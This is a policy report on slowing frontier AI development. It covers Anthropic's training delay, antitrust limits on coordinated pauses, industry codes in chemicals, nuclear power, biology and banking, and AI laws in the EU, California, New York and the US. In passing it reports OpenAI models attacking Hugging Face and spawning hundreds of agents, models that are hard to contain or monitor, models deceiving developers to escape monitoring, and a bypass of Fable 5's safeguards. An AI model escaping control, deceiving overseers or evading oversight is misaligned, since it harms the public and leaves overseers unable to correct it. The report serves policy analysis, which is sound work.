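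Amodei announced the last three steps in the table on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing. By then he had moved on to proposing legislation, and he presented these steps as a first attempt to follow his own principles voluntarily. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft. If Amodei isn't satisfied by January, the delay will continue.

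Tech Trenches doubts that this means much. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself when the work is good enough. Anthropic had also already told prospective investors, in its filing of 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining by more than a month. But the filing makes the claim more believable because, as Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the rest if they were allowed to see the training schedule and publish what they saw.

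Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The essay may have had nothing to do with the rise, because MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day and index funds had to buy it. Still, the case doesn't support chief executives who believe that shareholders will punish any delay.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable measure of what Anthropic might lose to its competitors. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, published in December 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project tried to measure what the world gains. The median estimate from its modelling was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

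A six-week delay can shrink that much because Anthropic has put off one training run while its smaller-scale research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods, so a run that starts in January will benefit from ideas that were not ready in November. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If the new model made research 6% faster (a made-up figure), getting it 42 days late would lose 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The forecasters' own model is more elaborate. If another company was going to develop the dangerous capabilities first, the delay does not postpone them.

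The same calculation gives a delay of less than one day for the 14-day wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Both figures would grow if each new model sped up research more than the last, as Amodei fears. But at two or three days each, Anthropic would need about 120 to 180 such delays to gain the extra year that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

The forecast doesn't account for how well Anthropic uses the time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the next model, or six weeks of alignment work catches a serious flaw before training starts, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. Amodei made much the same point in September when he wrote that the stakes were too high for pacing to be "an empty exercise".

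### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also withhold a model from the public but keep using it internally. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

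Withholding a model from release reduces the risk that criminals will use it to plan attacks, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. For example, the models that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own test models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Withholding a model may not slow the race either. The company gives up revenue from customers, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, which is the advantage that matters most for getting ahead. Outside researchers can't test the model, and rivals have to guess how far ahead the company is. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier, this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

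A pause on public releases is therefore a poor guide to how much a company is slowing down. Anthropic's training delay addresses the problem more directly, because staff can't use a model before it is trained. The 14-day wait does too, but with a large exception for alignment, security and safety work, which can begin at once. As Tech Trenches points out, the company itself decides where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. That boundary is often unclear, since teaching a model to follow complicated instructions more faithfully, for example, could make it both safer and better at AI research. Amodei also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally as well as commercially, which suggests that Anthropic has sometimes made its own staff wait.

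### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk can't simply talk to one another and agree to stop. There are only four of them, and all say that AI poses a huge risk. The answer is partly that each would have to trust the others not to cheat, and partly that their lawyers might tell them not to talk.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, typically including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead, a specialist in competition law, warns that a joint pause has exactly the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors would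 be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead assesses three versions of the scheme.

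| How companies pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead | Weakness as a way to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement | A company that stops has no assurance that others will |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, though one company's failed test still restricts another's output | Everything depends on the auditor |
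| All sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because a court might condemn it as illegal per se | They still have to detect cheating |

The more dependable companies make a pause, the more legal risk they face. To trust one another, they need commitments, notifications, inspections and consequences for cheating, and anyone suing them could use each of these to prove an unlawful agreement.

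Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the ban as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not buying or selling anything. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and it would owe triple damages if it lost.

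In February 2026, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety, and Felstead suggests that new guidelines could explain when a pause would get the more lenient test. Such guidelines would help but leave some legal risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs don't have to follow the federal agencies' enforcement choices. The Mercatus Center (2026), a pro-market research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that collaboration in AI can be good for competition, but it listed output restriction and "the suppression of innovation" among the harms that should concern them. Those terms come close to describing a deliberate slowdown.

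Amodei asked for antitrust waivers in September. The White House accord gave the six companies a place to discuss safety standards, but it is a voluntary statement and can't change the Sherman Act, even with the president's signature. Felstead also warns against a general antitrust exemption. A few companies already dominate frontier AI, and they could use safety talks to hide ordinary collusion.

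Altman disagrees that the law is a reason to wait. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as saying that companies don't need an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. He is right about steps that a company takes alone. Nothing in Felstead's analysis suggests that the law would prevent Anthropic from delaying its next model by six months instead of six weeks, or OpenAI from publishing its training schedule. OpenAI has already published one measure of its progress, the perplexity of its base models over time. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) OpenAI suggested that this measure could help with pacing, since companies can hardly agree to limit the pace of progress before they agree on how to measure it.

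Competition law can therefore explain why the four leaders did not follow their joint endorsement with a joint pause, but not why each company's own delays were so short. The companies more likely kept those delays short because they feared falling behind. A waiver of competition law would remove that fear only if the companies then reached an agreement they could verify.

Felstead thinks the safest legal protection would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its models reach specified thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. In June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one. By November Amodei was also asking for legislation, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

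## Have industry codes worked in other dangerous industries?

Industry codes tend to appear in industries that citizens and governments see as inherently unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control, as Nash found when studying the environmental codes of American trade associations. The chemical and nuclear industries both wrote codes after a disaster, with very different results. Biologists agreed on rules before any accident. The state inspects banks, but Dario Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, so its record matters too.

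### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. (Canadian companies had launched the original version in 1985.)

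The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it expelled none in the code's first decade. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the weak enforcement, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another.

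In the best-known test of the code, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

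Companies in the programme started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the code did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. But no version of the analysis showed that the code helped members improve.

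Lenox (2004) discusses the problems such a code faces in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also stop trying once membership protects them from criticism. And a company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it helped earn it.

The code may have done some good outside its membership. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted the attention of activists and regulators to the companies that hadn't joined.

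Later research on the same period is mixed. One comparison of plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution at participating plants by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But a study of 2,963 plants over those years found that the code made accidents less likely. Both results make sense if companies worked hardest on problems the public would notice, since an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation and slightly higher emissions rarely do. A similar AI code might prevent embarrassing incidents fairly well but do much less about a hidden flaw in a model.

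The association eventually tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his work with Lenox for directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

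The evidence on certification is less encouraging. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. This is a weaker explanation for the emissions result, because plants report emissions every year. More likely, certifiers were checking management systems, and a company can record its pollution carefully without reducing it. Audits under the White House accord could have the same problem.

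### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict federal ones. That December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because companies had realised that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

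A shared reputation can lead companies to hide problems as well as fix them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an early example. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. In 2010 a typical team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent staff and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site, watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and gave the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. At a private meeting each year, INPO's president told the chief executives of all 26 companies every plant's grade. Any chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain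 it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Plant owners face financial and regulatory penalties as well as peer pressure. According to Trout, they must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the insurer they jointly own, and INPO's inspections help set their premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also close a plant or revoke its licence. INPO does not publish its grades, but it tells the NRC about serious problems.

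At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984 onward, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

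INPO also addresses Dave Karpf's question about evaluators' pay by matching the industry's salaries. But the money comes from the companies it inspects, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when they fund it. The group has also accused INPO of being too lenient with some plants.

In 2010, INPO's chief executive gave the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill figures showing large improvements at American nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, and plants were producing 91% of their maximum output, up from 63%. These are INPO's own figures, however, and there was no comparable group of American plants outside the scheme.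 Federal regulation also became stricter after 1979, so INPO wasn't solely responsible for the improvement.

INPO also had an unusually easy industry to work with. King and Lenox note that there were few companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. A power company that closed a reactor for repairs generally didn't have to fear that a rival would take its customers. Even so, the industry needed an accident before it acted. Trout points out that from 1975 federal law made every operator help pay for a major accident at any other operator's plant, yet nobody created an organization like INPO until after Three Mile Island.

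### Biology: a pause before any accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford, who had already put off such an experiment, and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but by most accounts scientists followed it.

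In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants. Committees at each institution reviewed experiments, and an institution that broke the rules could lose its funding.

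No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but the rules may not be the reason. The danger turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can agree to stop, and keep to the agreement, while still unsure how great the danger is.

The researchers gave up little by stopping, though. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a small part of biology, so they could work on something else. A scientist who waited might lose the credit for a discovery, but had no investors expecting a return on billions of dollars. American biologists also depended heavily on one public funder. Private money funds frontier AI, so no agency can make AI companies comply by threatening to withdraw grants.

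Restraint became harder as the potential rewards grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing other groups to clone the gene for insulin, and used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. By then companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976, hoped to sell products made through gene cloning. The NIH rules did not bind companies that used their own money, so their compliance was voluntary.

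### Banking: inspectors with a desk in the building

Amodei hopes that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express. In November he made embedded evaluators one of the five elements of the AI law he would like to see.

Governments supervise banks because one failure can start a panic, and because insured deposits put public money at risk. American regulators keep permanent teams at the largest banks. These teams can see internal documents and question staff, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. Supervisors also carry out formal examinations, which can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks. An examination's fixed structure makes it hard to cut corners, but also hard to keep up with a bank that is changing quickly. AI evaluators would have this problem too, since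 a company can change its training methods within days.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, some large American banks were supervised under a voluntary scheme and others under a compulsory one. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary programme that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and other firms had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. Citigroup had government supervisors with legal authority on its premises, but they did not prevent it from needing $45 billion of public money in 2008.

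One explanation is regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to side with the companies they inspect. In a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks. Capture can happen without bribery, because an inspector who spends every day among a bank's staff depends on them for information, gets used to their view of what is normal, and may hope to work there one day. Moving inspectors between companies reduces the danger, but each move loses some of the detailed knowledge they were embedded to gain. AI evaluators may be especially prone to capture, because they come from the same small professional world as the people they would be checking.

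Bank supervisors also lack a clear standard. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Removing all risk would severely restrict lending, so supervisors must use their own judgment. Their purpose is so general that people can blame almost any bank failure partly on them, as many did after the failures of spring 2023. The disasters that supervisors prevent mostly stay confidential, so it is hard to tell how well supervision works.

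An evaluator at an AI company would be in a similar position. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks set no numerical limit on risk, so an evaluator could report a skipped test but would have no agreed standard for judging whether the remaining risk was too high.

### How frontier AI compares

King lists features that effective programmes share, including a threat from government or campaigners, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The table compares the four cases and frontier AI on these and related conditions. The four cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters.

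| Condition | Chemicals, before 2005 | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA, from 1976 | Large banks, before 2008 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None in practice | Higher insurance costs, shutdown | Loss of grants | Fines and restrictions | None from the industry's own body |
| Outside checking | None required | INPO and the NRC | Local committees and NIH | Supervisors on site | At some companies, by invitation |
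| Few firms | No, about 180 members | Yes, 26 by 2010 | No, but one main funder | Yes, among the largest | Yes |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Regulator ready to step in | Not linked to the code | Yes | Yes, through funding | Yes, but too deferential | Partly |
| Weak commercial rivalry | No | Yes | At first | No | No |

AI's main advantage in making an industry code work is its small number of companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members develop shared safety practices and exchange some information about threats. Six companies can meet in one room, as INPO's 26 chief executives did. But neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six, so even excellent Forum rules might not cover the careless rival that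 its members say they fear.

AI companies' reputations are partly tied together. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, which is close to how nuclear executives thought after Three Mile Island. Trout also expects a serious AI accident to damage the whole industry. But a smaller accident could send one company's customers to its competitors, who would then have less reason to help it improve. Nuclear companies lent staff to struggling plants, but OpenAI seems unlikely to lend Anthropic its best engineers for two years.

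The Forum does not appear to inspect its members or punish them. Trout sees it as the possible germ of an AI version of INPO, but with "a very long way to go". Nor does it have an insurer to give membership some force. In 2025 the specialised AI insurance on sale covered small and medium accidents, not catastrophes. Trout wants to make catastrophe cover compulsory for frontier developers. (Trout works for an AI insurer, though the company did not fund the research.)

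Outside checking is improving now that Anthropic has let evaluators in, but companies can't make it independent by themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing deployed AI systems under four kinds of authority, including national law and industry self-regulation. Self-regulation came out weakest. It was the best setting for only one method, letting outsiders see a model's written reasoning, and three others couldn't work under it at all. Those three use cryptography or secure hardware to prove facts such as which model produced an answer, and the proof is worth little unless someone independent vouches for it. Ansari concludes that such verification "cannot be operated through voluntary governance alone".

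That conclusion follows partly from a definition. Ansari counts a scheme as self-regulation only if it has no independent certifier, and accepts that companies could jointly create such a certifier, with accredited laboratories or outside auditors. The finding is therefore a good argument for independent verification, but it doesn't show that the verifier has to be a government. The ratings of the four settings are also one person's judgment.

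The case for a government role depends more on what happens after a verifier finds a problem. INPO could take its concerns about Peach Bottom to a regulator with the power to close the plant. The US government has no regular procedure for ordering an AI company to stop after an evaluator's warning. The European Union is closer to the nuclear arrangement because its Code of Practice is backed by law.

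A voluntary code can also weaken the regulator it depends on. American electricity companies persuaded the Environmental Protection Agency to rely on their own plan for managing coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations, rather than regulate it. In 2008 a dam holding the ash failed in Tennessee, and more than a billion gallons spilled across the surrounding land and into rivers.

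## What does the law now force AI companies to do?

Frontier AI had no equivalent of America's nuclear regulator when companies signed their first pledges in 2023, but lawmakers have since passed laws aimed at the largest developers. As of early December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea require those developers to manage severe risks, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. China also regulates AI services, but mostly to prevent other harms. None of these laws sets a probability of catastrophe above which a company must stop.

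### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest safety duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers dangers specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or society as a whole. This definition includes human extinction as well as much smaller harms.

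The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let companies build more capable models with less of it. The European Commission must amend the threshold when such improvements make it out of date, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which gives the text as of July 2026. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies must notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk, even if the model is open-source.

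A company with such a model has four main duties. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the company to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

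The Act uses a form of co-regulation, leaving the details to a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act's duties.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, and neither have Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. For companies that sign, the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the Code. Those that don't can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

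The safety chapter applies only to companies whose models have systemic risk. They must plan for four dangers in particular: loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Zhang and colleagues note that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to delay. CSET thought the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

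### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to adopt a framework to ensure that systemic risks from their models "are acceptable", in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Code doesn't define "acceptable". It calls for each company to divide every major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether to go ahead with a model. At least one tier must describe capabilities the model has not reached yet. Companies can choose whether to include probability estimates.

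The company must also justify its thresholds, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists among the standards it uses to judge companies. If a company concludes that a risk is unacceptable, the Code commits it to stop developing, selling or using the model until it has fixed the problem. This is stricter than most of what companies have promised voluntarily, but it applies only once the company itself judges the risk unacceptable.

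A template by METR shows how little the Code specifies. Its sample wording for companies gives a circular definition of an unacceptable tier, as a level at which the risk "would be unacceptable, without adequate safety and security measures". The template tells companies to consider the scale and probability of the harm, with a margin for uncertainty, but it suggests no limit for either. Companies can also change the wording, since the Code doesn't prescribe any.

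However, a company that sells its models in Europe does not have the final say over its risk threshold, even if it is American. The European Commission can conclude that a model poses a serious systemic risk even if its developer disagrees, and require the developer to reduce that risk. The voluntary frameworks give no outside body the power to reject a company's idea of acceptable risk. Nobody yet knows how much risk the Commission would allow.

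### Four months of European enforcement

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

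(Lawmakers did postpone other parts of the Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Those rules concern how people use AI, in hiring for example, and the delay does not affect the duties on frontier models.)

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to help it test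 models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

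On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI models created more than 700 agents. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so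 a regulator needs its own way to detect them.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to check on companies very often. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November it also joined an open letter arguing that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should learn to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

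The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or withdrawn any model so far, but it has had the new powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence of how determined it is. When it gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months but took two years to impose a fine. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time, so the Commission would have to act much faster to stop a dangerous one in time.

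### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who warn the authorities.

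SB 53 is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risks from such use, including the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, but the public doesn't see them.

The law counts a danger as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Britain's HSE chose a similar number of deaths for its limit on accidents at major industrial sites, but unlike HSE, California's lawmakers didn't say how often such an incident would be tolerable.

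A developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report other critical safety incidents. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, unless the developer designed a test to provoke the deception. OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to California, even though it is the best-known loss of control so far.

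California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties, and a company with $50 billion in annual sales takes in that much in about ten minutes. A court case could still hurt a company's reputation or reveal embarrassing documents, but the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company from a valuable release.

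The attorney general does not seem to have brought a case under SB 53 yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied. In November Virkkunen said that several US states were investigating the recent incidents, though she didn't say under which laws.

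New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. It has similar thresholds and also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

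The legislature had originally passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. The standard had no numerical threshold, but a court, rather than the company's own framework, would have decided what it meant. The changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed the prohibition.

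President Trump has tried to override state laws like these. He signed an executive order against them in December 2025, and AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that he argued a patchwork of rules could stifle the industry. In March 2026 his administration sent Congress recommendations for a single national approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). A president can use an executive order to direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law, but overriding the law generally requires an act of Congress. Congress has not passed such an act, and a bill that Democrats were reworking in November would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

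### A voluntary federal scheme and a forced withdrawal

No federal law in the United States requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

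According to the order, its section on these models does not authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new ones. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. But the order left the government's other existing powers in place.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used one of them to order Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to carry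 out cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A senior White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed with it. The government did not publicly disclose any specific threat, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

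Commerce lifted the order on 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also had to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these conditions in private, and no other company can be sure the same conditions would satisfy the government.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

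Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes these events add up to a licensing system. He made the case in Lawfare in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article about what the public still doesn't know. His fullest argument is in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the government now sets the standard for powerful models, influences who gets early access and decides when a company may release them to the public. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "voluntary" request has good reason to treat it as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

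Conner is right about the pressure on companies, but the evidence consists of one forced withdrawal and one delay that OpenAI agreed to. A company that released a model without consulting the government would not clearly be breaking any law, but it would risk a bad reaction from officials. An ordinary licensing system would tell companies what standard to meet and let them appeal a refusal, whereas the current system has no public standard.

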